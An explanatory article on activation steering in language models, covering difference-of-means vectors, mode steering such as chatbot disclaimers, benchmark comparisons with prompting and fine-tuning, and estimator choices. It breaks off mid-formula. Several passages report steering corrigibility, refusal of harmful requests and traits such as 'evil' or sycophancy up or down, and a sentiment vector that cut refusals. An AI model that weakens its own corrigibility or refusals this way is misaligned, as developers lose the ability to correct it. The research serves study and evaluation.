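# Steering language models into task modes by changing their activations

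## What a steering vector and a mode are

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs. It alters some of the numbers the model computes between reading text and writing it, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. The most common version adds one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, at one point in the computation. Researchers have used this to make models more or less flattering, more or less likely to refuse a request, and more cheerful in tone. Recent work uses the same operation to change how a model approaches a task, for example whether it chooses fixed categories before it starts sorting or arranges items as it goes.

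### From text to activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own ID number. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses the example of "cat", which a model's tokenizer might turn into ID 1777. A lookup table then turns the ID into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which revises it using the tokens that came before, so "bank" ends up with a different vector after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans. The model uses the vector from the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

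A model's activations are the vectors it computes while processing text, one for each token at each layer. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta that much of the steering literature uses, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A text of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 vectors, and steering typically changes only those at a single layer.

Each layer in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers from the AI company Anthropic, describes the parts of each layer as reading from a shared stream and adding their output to it. The running total for each token is the residual stream. Steering by addition is possible because a vector added from outside has the same form as a layer's own output, and every later layer reads it along with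 the rest.

### Adding a vector

Write h for the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer. Steering replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector, a list as long as h, and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes toward the behaviour that v stands for and a negative α pushes away from it. At α = 0 the original model is back, since nothing in its weights has changed.

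The simplest way to get v is to run the model on texts that show the behaviour and on texts that do not, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

v = (mean of h with the behaviour) − (mean of h without it)

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two texts with the behaviour give (2, 0) and (4, 2), whose mean is (3, 1). Two texts without it give (0, 1) and (2, 1), whose mean is (1, 1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives v = (2, 0). The texts also vary in their second number, but both groups have the same average there, so the second number of v is 0. If a new text has activation h = (1, 2), steering at α = 0.5 adds (1, 0) and gives (2, 2). Steering at α = −0.5 gives (0, 2), so the second number stays at 2 in both cases, whatever it encodes.

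Subtraction only removes what the two groups have in common. If the texts with the behaviour also happened to be longer or angrier, v would reflect length and anger too. Researchers usually guard against this with contrastive pairs, which are two texts that match in content and differ in the behaviour. Braun's example is a question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, labelled A and B. Two copies of the text are identical except for the final letter, which chooses 10 dollars now in one copy and waiting in the other. Braun runs both copies through the model, records the activation at that letter in each, and subtracts. Averaging the result over 250 such questions gives a vector for short-sighted preference.

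With paired data, averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the averages. In the two-dimensional example, the pairs differ by (2, −1) and (2, 1), which average to (2, 0) again. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) named this paired version in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, and the name is usually shortened to CAA. They add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, including each new token the model writes. Their questions are answered "A" or "B", and activations at the two letters always differ. The answer that shows the behaviour therefore has to be A in some questions and B in others, or the vector will partly encode the letter.

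The method's effect depends heavily on the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat for corrigibility, meaning readiness to accept changes from developers. The average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Steering had little effect on sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear. On multiple-choice questions, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. There are other ways to build a vector, but difference of means is the one to understand first.

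### A mode, and one worked case

A mode is a recognisable way of carrying out a task that a model can enter and leave. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, use the term "behavioral mode" for a concrete way of acting within a situation, and contrast it with trait labels such as "organized". They base this partly on an experiment in which they wrote 3,200 scenarios, each with two sensible courses of action, and recorded which one a model took when it chose for itself, advised a user or did a task. Results were stable within one such setting, where profiles from two halves of the scenarios correlated at 0.93, but the average correlation between first-person choices and tasks was 0.63. A model's answer about what it would do is therefore an imperfect guide to how it works, and a single label for its character hides the difference.

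The clearest small example of a mode is the voice chatbots use to deny having an inner life, as in "I'm just an AI" or "as a language model, I don't have feelings". In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked how much of this voice comes from a model's training and how much from the chat template, the fixed markers that software adds to a conversation to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Maczan used eight instruct models (models trained to follow instructions) with up to 9 billion parameters, and the eight base models they were made from. The instruct models answered the same prompts with and without the template. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored all 9,600 answers. Its labels for disclaimers matched a human's on all 87 answers that Maczan checked by hand, which is unsurprising because the disclaimers are easy to recognize.

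On prompts that invite a model to talk about itself, the base models disclaimed in 12% of answers, the instruct models without the template in 36%, and the same instruct models with the template in 53%. A second voice, in which the model reports feelings or wonder, fell from 15% of answers without the template to 1% with it. Both shifts appeared in all eight instruct models. The template also made the models talk about themselves more, which could inflate the count of disclaimers, but that increase cannot explain why talk of feelings nearly vanished. Maczan calls the template a switch, which is a little strong because it moves disclaimers from about a third of answers to about half.

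Maczan then looked for the voice in the activations of three of the models. For each model, Maczan computed a difference of means at the middle layer, subtracting the average activation while the model was not disclaiming from the average while it was. Maczan then added or subtracted this vector at every generated token, with α = 2. The table gives the share of answers that contained a disclaimer.

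| Model | No template | No template, vector added | Template | Template, vector added | Template, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Adding the vector without the template brings each model to or past the rate that the template produces. When the template is also used, the vector can raise or lower the rate.

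Maczan repeated the test with a random vector of the same length to check whether any change of that size would alter a model's behavior. The random vector had little effect in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen it cut disclaimers by 25 percentage points, more than the 10 points from subtracting the real vector, and Maczan has no confirmed explanation. The subtraction result for Qwen is therefore very weak evidence. The addition result is stronger evidence, because the real vector raised disclaimers by 30 points while the random one lowered them.

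The vector also copies only part of what the template does. Removing the template brings out talk of feelings, but subtracting the disclaimer vector mostly did not, which suggests that the two voices are not opposite ends of one scale. Maczan built a separate vector for the voice that reports feelings and compared the two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The values were between 0.17 and 0.44. Adding the second vector raised talk of feelings in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen, where that voice is too rare to give a clean direction. Moving a model out of one mode therefore does not automatically put it into the mode that an observer would call the opposite.

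### The assumption underneath

Adding the same v to every activation makes sense only if a behaviour corresponds to roughly the same direction across texts. This idea is a specific case of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah splits the hypothesis into two properties.

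Intensity as scaling means that a longer step in the same direction represents more of the same concept, so changing α adjusts the concept's strength. That strength can also be measured. The course notes in Northeastern University's *Week 2* do this by taking the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction, which is how far the activation reaches along that direction.

Composition as addition means that when two concepts are present together, the activation contains the sum of their vectors. In the two-dimensional example, let a second behaviour have the vector w = (0, 1). Adding 0.5v and w to h = (1, 2) gives (2, 3), with each vector moving h along a different axis. If w were (1, 1), adding it would also move h along the first axis, so someone who wanted only the second behaviour would also get some of the first. Olah's condition for avoiding this overlap is that the directions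 be perpendicular or nearly so, but real directions often are not. Braun describes a model that refused fewer harmful requests after researchers steered it toward positive sentiment.

The disclaimer study is a rough test of the scaling property. Adding more of the vector increased the behaviour, but only over a short range of α. Pooled over the three models with the template on, the disclaimer rate was 0.54 without steering, 0.55 at α = 1 and 0.77 at α = 2. At α = 3 it fell to 0.65, with 15% of the answers broken, and at α = 6 every answer was broken.

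*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false because some features have other shapes, such as the days of the week, which models place on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a failed case was not one of the features it covers. The survey proposes testing the claim for one feature at a time, in a named model, at a named layer and on a named set of data, and a given steering vector only requires the claim to hold within that scope.

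They also distinguish information that an observer can read off the activations with a linear formula from information that the model uses to produce its output. Maczan's study has evidence of both kinds. A simple classifier could tell from the activations whether a passage was disclaiming, with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score shows that the activations contain the information, but only the steering runs show that changing it changes what the model writes.

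### Early history

Steering vectors use a kind of arithmetic that researchers had already applied to words and images. In 2013 they found that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", and by 2016 others were adding smiles to generated faces by moving along a direction. Steering vectors for language models existed by 2022, but each one had to be found by a separate optimisation. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) removed that step by subtracting the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and adding the difference to the activations in other runs. A model steered this way continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Two months later, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a wider programme for both reading concepts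 from activations and controlling them, most simply by adding or subtracting a vector (R′ = R ± v). It also called for stronger evidence than correlation, which meant testing what happens when a direction is stimulated or suppressed, and whether the behaviour fails when the direction is removed and returns when it is restored. In December 2023 Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds, which averages out much of the noise in any one pair, and tested the method on chat models that already had safety training. Many later papers cite this work under the name Rimsky and the year 2024, when it appeared at a conference.

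## Whether to steer activations, write a prompt or fine-tune

A developer who wants fewer disclaimers from a chatbot can build a steering vector, as Maczan did, write "do not mention that you are an AI" in the prompt, or train the model on answers without disclaimers. The same three options exist for any other mode. The evidence favours trying a prompt first, because it needs the least access and usually does the least damage. Steering is worth the extra work mainly when a prompt is too weak or when the strength of the effect has to be adjustable.

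### What each option needs

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while prompting and steering do not. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares the three methods on eight criteria, including reliability, reversibility and the resources required. Prompting needs little data or computation, but a small change in wording or in the order of examples can change the result. Full fine-tuning is usually reliable on the task it targets, but it needs a lot of data and computation and can erase other abilities. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs less computation because it trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed.

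Access to the model often determines the choice. Steering requires reading and editing activations, which in practice means using an open-weight model or one's own. Outside users of the strongest commercial models can prompt them but cannot steer them.

| Option | Access needed | Data and computing | Strength at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text in and out | An instruction, perhaps a few examples | Changes only by rewording |
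| Bias on output probabilities | Scores for the next token | Labelled texts in which to count words | Continuous |
| Difference of means | Activations | Contrastive examples and one pass through them | Continuous |
| Learned steering | Activations, plus training through the frozen model | From dozens of examples to thousands of instructions | Continuous |
| Fine-tuning or LoRA | Weights | Examples of the wanted output and a training run | Usually fixed after training |

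Steering, prompting and fine-tuning can all have unintended effects on a model's behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports how steering affected 67 behaviours in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often lopsided. Steering toward one behaviour could amplify a second, while steering toward the second suppressed the first. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of these effects, so a developer cannot rule out side effects by checking that the vectors are nearly perpendicular.

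### SteerScope

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest comparison so far, using a set of tests called SteerScope on 23 methods. Nineteen edit activations, two are prompts, and two change weights (LoRA and full fine-tuning). The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The main prompting baseline was an instruction written for each target by another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

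The task was to bring a given concept into answers to ordinary requests. There were 500 concepts, each with 72 contrastive pairs for training. GPT-4o-mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, which is the first of SteerScope's 15 metrics. Eleven more measure side effects:

- fluency and relevance to the request
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and obedience to checkable instructions
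- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The other three metrics measure transfer to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much its results depend on the choice of examples.

Yang and colleagues combine the eleven side effects into one number by expressing each loss as a share of that test's range and averaging them. If fluency fell from 2.0 to 1.6 on its scale of 0 to 2 and nothing else changed, the loss would be 0.2 and the composite would be 0.2 / 11, or about 0.02. A-PSR, a learned method that imitates the effect of a prompt at every layer, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one. Its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, which are average losses of 11% and 12% of a test's range.

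In both models and at every strength the researchers tried, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt, as A-PSR did, also had larger composite side effects. In general, both the effect and the side effects grew as the strength increased. Methods that take a direction straight from activation statistics, such as difference of means, usually had a worse trade-off than methods that learn their intervention.

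Weighting eleven such different tests equally is debatable, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of sets for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger one, no competitor beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. When they drew weights concentrated on a few tests, the figures fell to 89% and 92%. Someone who cares about only one or two of these side effects might therefore find a method that beats the prompt, but probably won't.

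### Reading the cross-lingual results

SteerScope also tests requests in languages other than English. For 50 concepts, Yang and colleagues used matching requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and kept each method's strength fixed. In the table below, the first number in each pair is for English and the second is the average for the other four languages. Gains and losses are in points on a scale of 0 to 2, relative to the same model without steering.

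| Model | Method | Concept gain | Lost relevance | Lost fluency | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 2B | Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 2B | A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 2B | LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 9B | Prompt | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.95 |
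| 9B | Difference of means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 9B | A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 9B | LoRA | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.51 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.94 |

Retention comes from an overall score, the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept (C), relevance (I) and fluency (F):

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. Retention is this score's improvement in the other languages divided by its improvement in English.

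Difference of means does badly on the smaller model. In English it adds 0.31 points of the concept but lowers relevance by almost as much. In the other languages it adds just as much of the concept, but both losses more than double. Retention is therefore low (0.46) because the answers get worse, even though the vector still works outside English.

A-PSR, by contrast, has a large effect and moderate side effects. On the 9B model, it adds 30% more of the concept than the prompt does but loses five times as much relevance. Its overall score in English still improves more than the prompt's (by 1.18 against 1.03) because that score is the harmonic mean of only three ratings. The prompt does better when the other side effects are included.

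LoRA produces a larger concept gain than the prompt in the smaller model but a smaller gain in the larger model. Yang and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration per model and ran full fine-tuning on just 20 concepts, so this is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. Retention can also be misleading on its own. The highest retention on the 9B model, 1.23, came from a direction taken from a simple classifier, whose concept gain in English was only 0.23 points.

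The choice also depends on how much labelled data is available. With only 24 labelled answers per concept on the 9B model, A-PSR raised the overall score by 0.91 and difference of means raised it by 0.21. The prompt, which needs no labelled answers, raised it by 1.06.

### What two small models cannot show

Gemma 2 came out in 2024, and even its 9B version is far smaller than current leading models, so SteerScope cannot show whether its ranking holds for those models or for models that reason at length before they answer. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, which should make prompting more effective, but learned steering also did better on the 9B model than on the 2B one. Every single-layer method used layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model and half of the way through the 9B model. Some of these methods might have done better at a different layer.

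The task, making a model mention a concept even where it does not fit, also differs from changing a mode, such as making the model hint instead of answering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests that the kind of target matters a lot. It tests personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. On Gemma 2 9B, difference of means scored 2.76 at the broadest level and 0.07 at the most specific, while prompting stayed near 3.0 at all three levels. A learned vector fell less, from 2.94 to 1.72. If this pattern extends to modes, steering could plausibly make a tutor give more hints, but a rule about which step to hint at would belong in the prompt.

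### AxBench and the methods that followed

Prompting also came first in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the earlier benchmark from which SteerScope takes its concept list and judging prompts. *AxBench* compared methods on the same two Gemma models using the overall score above. Averaged over two layers in each model, prompting scored 0.89, LoRA 0.62 and difference of means 0.24. Features from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once, scored 0.17. But difference of means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, slightly better than asking a language model.

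Later learned methods closed the gap on this benchmark, as these scores at layer 20 show.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Prompt | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| HyperSteer | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| A-PSR | 0.87 | 1.12 |

In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) replace the separate vector for each concept with a network that generates vectors as needed. The network starts as a copy of the model it will steer, with some later layers removed. Its inputs are a description such as "use C++ syntax" and the steered model's activations on the user's request, and its output is a vector to add at layer 20. Sun and colleagues trained it on up to 16,000 descriptions. On descriptions not used in training, it scored 0.61 and 0.93, compared with 0.76 and 1.09 for prompting. A version without access to the user's request scored 0.37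 and 0.63, so a good vector seems to depend on the request as well as the concept.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) developed A-PSR in *Steer Like the LLM* after measuring how a prompt changes activations. They found that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas a fixed vector shifts them equally at every token. A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench because it expressed the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model its answers were noticeably less relevant. This fits SteerScope's finding that A-PSR's stronger effect comes with more damage.

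Sparse autoencoders may also work better than their result suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got close to the LoRA score by using labelled data to choose and name the features. Prompting still ranks first, because LoRA scored well below it.

### Changing the output probabilities

A developer can also adjust the model's scores for the next token instead of its activations. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) first use word counts to calculate how strongly each token is associated with the target, such as elementary-level texts as opposed to intermediate and advanced ones. Then, at each step, they take the model's 100 most likely next tokens and add a fixed bias to the scores of the half that best fits the target.

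A bias of 1.5 multiplies a token's weight by about 4.5. If "use" had a probability of 0.2 and "utilise" 0.4, this bias on "use" alone would make it more than twice as likely as "utilise". With a bias of 1.5, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 84.5% of texts at the intended reading level, compared with 37.1% for prompting. The share was 64.7% at a bias of 1.0, and it fell above 1.5 because the bias began to override the context.

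The comparison favors the method because An and colleagues used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions. With three reading levels, 37% is close to guessing. The method is still attractive when a provider exposes token scores but not activations, and when word choice clearly distinguishes the target. It is less promising for a mode like hinting, since a hint and a full answer can use much the same words.

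### Training adjustable adherence

*DIAL* (2026) describes a way to choose how strongly a model follows an instruction. It starts from the model's next-token probabilities with and without the instruction, and combines them at an adherence level k:

p(k) ∝ p(without)^(1−k) × p(with)^k

At k = 1, this is ordinary prompting. Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the instruction raises the probability of the first from 0.1 to 0.4. The formula gives that word a probability of 0.21 at k = 0.5 and 0.8 at k = 2. Computing the probabilities with and without the instruction takes two passes through the model per token. DIAL avoids this by training a small adapter to reproduce the result in one pass, which preserves 96% to 99% of the original throughput. The adapter edits activations while the model's weights stay frozen, so DIAL is a form of learned steering.

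On Gemma 2 9B, the concept score rose steadily from 0.20 at k = 0.5 to 1.42 at k = 2. Stating a level from 0 to 2 in the prompt did not give comparable control. Training the adapter took about 4 GPU-hours, compared with 102 for HyperSteer. At k = 2, the adapter roughly matched prompting on AxBench's overall score (1.06 versus 1.05). But on instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, it satisfied only 54% of prompts, compared with 73% for ordinary prompting.

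### When steering is the better choice

The case for steering is clearest when the strength of the effect has to be adjustable. The best evidence for this is DIAL's smooth range of concept scores. A plain difference-of-means vector can also be scaled, but its useful range may be narrow, as it was for the disclaimer vector.

**If a prompt helps but is not enough, steering can be added to it.** Heyman and Vandeputte did this for formatting instructions with a single-layer version of their method. On Gemma 2 9B, accuracy rose from 85.7% with the prompt alone to 93.1% with both, and coherence hardly changed. On Mistral 7B, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100. Combining a prompt with DIAL at k = 1 raised the AxBench score from 1.05 to 1.20.

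Steering can work better than prompting when the target is a broad trait and there is enough data to learn an intervention. Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), with coherence held at the level prompting achieves. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a learned intervention called A-PSR scored 83.9 out of 100 for expressing the trait, while prompting scored 71.6. On two Llama models the difference was about one point. The simplest kind of steering vector, a difference of means at a single layer, scored only 34.8 on Qwen.

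**Steering may be suitable when the strongest possible effect matters more than the damage.** In SteerScope, A-PSR produced much larger concept gains than the prompt did. That could suit an experiment meant to provoke a behaviour, but it is a poor choice for a product that also has to answer the question.

**Steering briefly can be enough.** In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) add the vector only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the next few tokens. Later tokens still attend to the altered activations, and the text has already started in a different direction. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token while preserving more of the model's general ability. The trade-off was competitive with prompting and in some settings better. SteerScope did not test this, so its figures may overstate the side effects of steering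 that stops early.

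## Building the direction

To build a steering vector, a developer writes contrasting texts that do and don't show the behaviour, reads activations from some of their tokens, turns those activations into one vector, and removes the parts of it that are unrelated to the behaviour. Recent results suggest that the first two steps matter at least as much as the third, although many papers treat them as setup and concentrate on the third.

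### Writing the contrast

For a tutor that gives hints, one group of texts would contain hints and the other full answers, ideally to the same questions. The two groups need the same mix of questions, formats and lengths. How individual texts are paired does not affect a difference of means, which depends only on the two averages. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) randomly paired their 128 examples of faults such as toxicity with faultless ones.

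With several modes, there is also a choice of what to subtract. To build a hinting vector, we can take the average activation for hints and subtract either the average for full answers or the average across all modes in the data, including hinting, explaining and challenging. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average across all classes and finds that this alone improves on an ordinary difference of means.

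### Which activations to read

The choice of which tokens to read activations from can determine whether a steering vector works. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Steering Signals Come From* on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the method of intervention fixed. Their 20 target behaviours fell into four families: mentioning an everyday thing such as coffee, adopting a mood or style, refusing every request, and answering with nonsense.

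They built each vector from 16 prompts. For an emoji-heavy style, the shortest source was an emoji-filled answer alone. Another source paired an instruction to use emoji with a question, but had no answer, and a third had all three parts. From each source they took either the activations at the last token or the average over all tokens. A steered answer counted as a success if another language model judged that it showed the behaviour and was still readable. The table gives the average success rate across the three models.

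| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Answer only | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The best vectors come from the last token before the answer, when the model has processed the instruction and is about to start its answer. Ye and colleagues call this point an execution boundary. The answer-only texts give the weakest vectors, even though they show the behaviour most plainly.

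They then wrote prompts that end just before the target behaviour would appear. For the target "dog", one prompt ends at "Mornings feel easier when I see my". They put an instruction and three complete examples before each unfinished answer and read the activations at the last token. This gave success rates of 39% on Llama, 64% on Qwen and 63% on Gemma, compared with 12%, 19% and 28% for averages over answer-only texts. The three examples worked much less well without the instruction.

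Tasks with one-word answers test this idea more cleanly than moods and styles do. A model halfway through an angry sentence has already written angry text and is about to write more, but a model asked for the opposite of "big" has finished the task once it writes "small". Across 16 such tasks, vectors taken from just before the answer steered far better than vectors taken from texts that included the answer.

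The success rates are the best over many layers and strengths, so they overstate how well every source works. But when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested on another, the prompts with an instruction and examples still beat answer-only averages by 25 to 41 percentage points. Answer-only text is therefore worth avoiding, but there is less reason to leave out the answer when the source also includes the instruction and question. With difference of means on Gemma, the last token before the answer scored 0.77, and averaging over the prompt and answer together scored 0.79.

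### Tail subtraction

The activation just before a behaviour also encodes the question, the chat format and the half-finished sentence. Tail subtraction removes these by running the model twice. The first run uses the full prompt, with the instruction, the examples and the unfinished answer about mornings. The second uses only the last question and its unfinished answer. Both runs end in the same words, but only the first includes the instruction and examples that lead the model to continue with "dog". Subtracting the second activation from the first leaves mostly their effect, and averaging the differences over the 16 prompts gives the vector. An ordinary negative prompt would replace the unfinished sentence too, so less of the shared content would cancel.

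On Gemma, the averaged vector had a success rate of 0.29 with nothing subtracted, 0.60 with ordinary negatives and 0.86 with tail subtraction. The order was the same on the other two models, Llama (0.17, 0.35 and 0.55) and Qwen (0.41, 0.58 and 0.73).

Ye and colleagues argue that tail subtraction improves most on ordinary negatives when the two runs have the most in common, but their results only partly support this. Llama's two activations were the least alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.55 compared with 0.82 for Qwen, yet the improvement was larger in Llama than in Qwen.

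### From activations to one vector

The main ways of producing a vector, or estimators, make different assumptions.

| Estimator | How it produces v | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Subtracts one group's average activation from the other's | The behaviour shifts activations by roughly the same vector each time |
| First principal component | Finds the line along which the differences between pairs vary most | The behaviour is the main source of that variation |
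| Linear probe | Trains a classifier to separate the groups and uses its weights | The direction that separates the groups also changes the output |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Picks directions from a dictionary learned in advance | The dictionary contains the behaviour, or parts that add up to it |
| Vector trained by gradient descent | Adjusts v until the steered model favours the wanted text | The sample texts represent the behaviour |
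| Vector trained on preferences | Adjusts v to favour one response over another | The two responses differ in the behaviour and little else |

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that difference of means gives the best single vector for moving each activation without the behaviour close to its partner with it, measured by average squared distance. This follows from a basic property of averages, and it does not guarantee that closer activations produce better text.

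They also compared estimators on Llama 2 7B Chat, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. Steering with difference of means gave the target answer an average probability of 71%, compared with 56% for a linear probe and 53% for the first principal component. Difference of means came first on all seven behaviours, but in free text it came first on only four, and the probe came first on the other three. On multiple-choice questions where the model already preferred the target answer, difference of means lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour, while the probe raised it slightly.

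The earlier two-dimensional example shows how a principal component can point in the wrong direction. The two pairs differed by (2, −1) and (2, 1), so the average difference is (2, 0). Principal component analysis usually begins by subtracting the average, which leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1). These vary only along the second axis, so the first component is (0, 1), perpendicular to the behaviour's direction. Without the subtraction, the first component would be (1, 0), which is correct.

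*TopoSteer* (2026) analyses a similar pattern in real data, where pairs also differ in whether the matching answer is positive or negative. In its analysis, this difference cancels in the average but still affects how the individual pairs spread out. A principal component also gives only a line, so someone has to work out which direction along it corresponds to more of the behaviour.

Principal components did better in other results. Xenos and colleagues used a version that subtracts the opposite group's average from each activation, which keeps the main shift in the data. On Gemma 2 9B, it scored only slightly below difference of means in all four of their tests. In the source study, the first principal component of the differences scored higher than difference of means on Gemma (0.83 against 0.77, at the last token of the prompt). Averaging the positive activations without subtracting any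 negatives scored only 0.21, so having a contrast mattered far more than the choice between the two estimators.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few parts. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder has one vector per feature, and it rebuilds the activation by multiplying each nonzero feature by its vector and adding the results. Each decoder vector is a direction in activation space, so a developer can use it for steering. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) uses an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B that turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, of which 256 are nonzero at a time.

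Choosing among so many features is difficult. Ye and colleagues took those that were active across all their prompts for a behaviour, tried each one and kept the best. This scored 0.70 on Gemma, a little below difference of means. Morise instead records how often each feature is active on texts in the target mode, then calculates which combination of decoder vectors would bring the model's rates closest to the recorded rates.

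Morise applied this to seven modes of asking a question in a discussion, such as asking about causes, evidence or alternatives. The prompt asked for a question on a topic, and only the vector specified the mode. With steering at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, 95% of the questions on average were in the intended mode, compared with 82% when the prompt named the mode. Most of the gap came from questions about scope, where steering reached 93% and prompting 26%. The comparison favours steering somewhat, because Morise reports results at the best steering strength for each mode. On Llama, prompting was much better for questions about causes (86% against 44%).

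Features that steer well do not always look relevant. In a separate experiment on safety, Morise found that six of the ten most influential features were most active on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", which have no direct connection to harm. Testing the effects of features is therefore a more reliable way to choose them than looking for plausible labels.

An autoencoder can also help separate the directions mixed together in an existing steering vector. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) matches each activation from texts that show the behaviour to its nearest neighbour from texts that don't, then trains an autoencoder on the differences. Each decoder vector is a candidate for one of the mixed directions, and steering with it shows its effect.

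### Training a vector on preferences

An estimator can train the vector v directly instead of computing it from recorded activations. Gradient descent adjusts only v, with the model's weights frozen, to make the wanted text more probable when the model runs with v added. This takes more compute than averaging, and with few examples v may capture their wording instead of the behaviour. But training optimises what the model writes, which may help explain why learned methods usually had the better trade-off in SteerScope.

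Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, argue that activations recorded at a supplied answer can misrepresent a behaviour. They gave a model a question about whether to keep buried gold secret or report it, and appended the letter for keeping it secret. They then added a wealth-seeking vector built from activations at such letters and let the model continue, but it recommended honesty. The activation at the letter reflected an answer that the model had read but was not going to act on, which fits the later finding about execution boundaries.

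Their method, BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization), uses a question with two complete responses, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite. For each response, it compares the probability with and without the vector:

Δ = log(probability with v / probability without v)

The loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(β(Δ_target − Δ_opposite))

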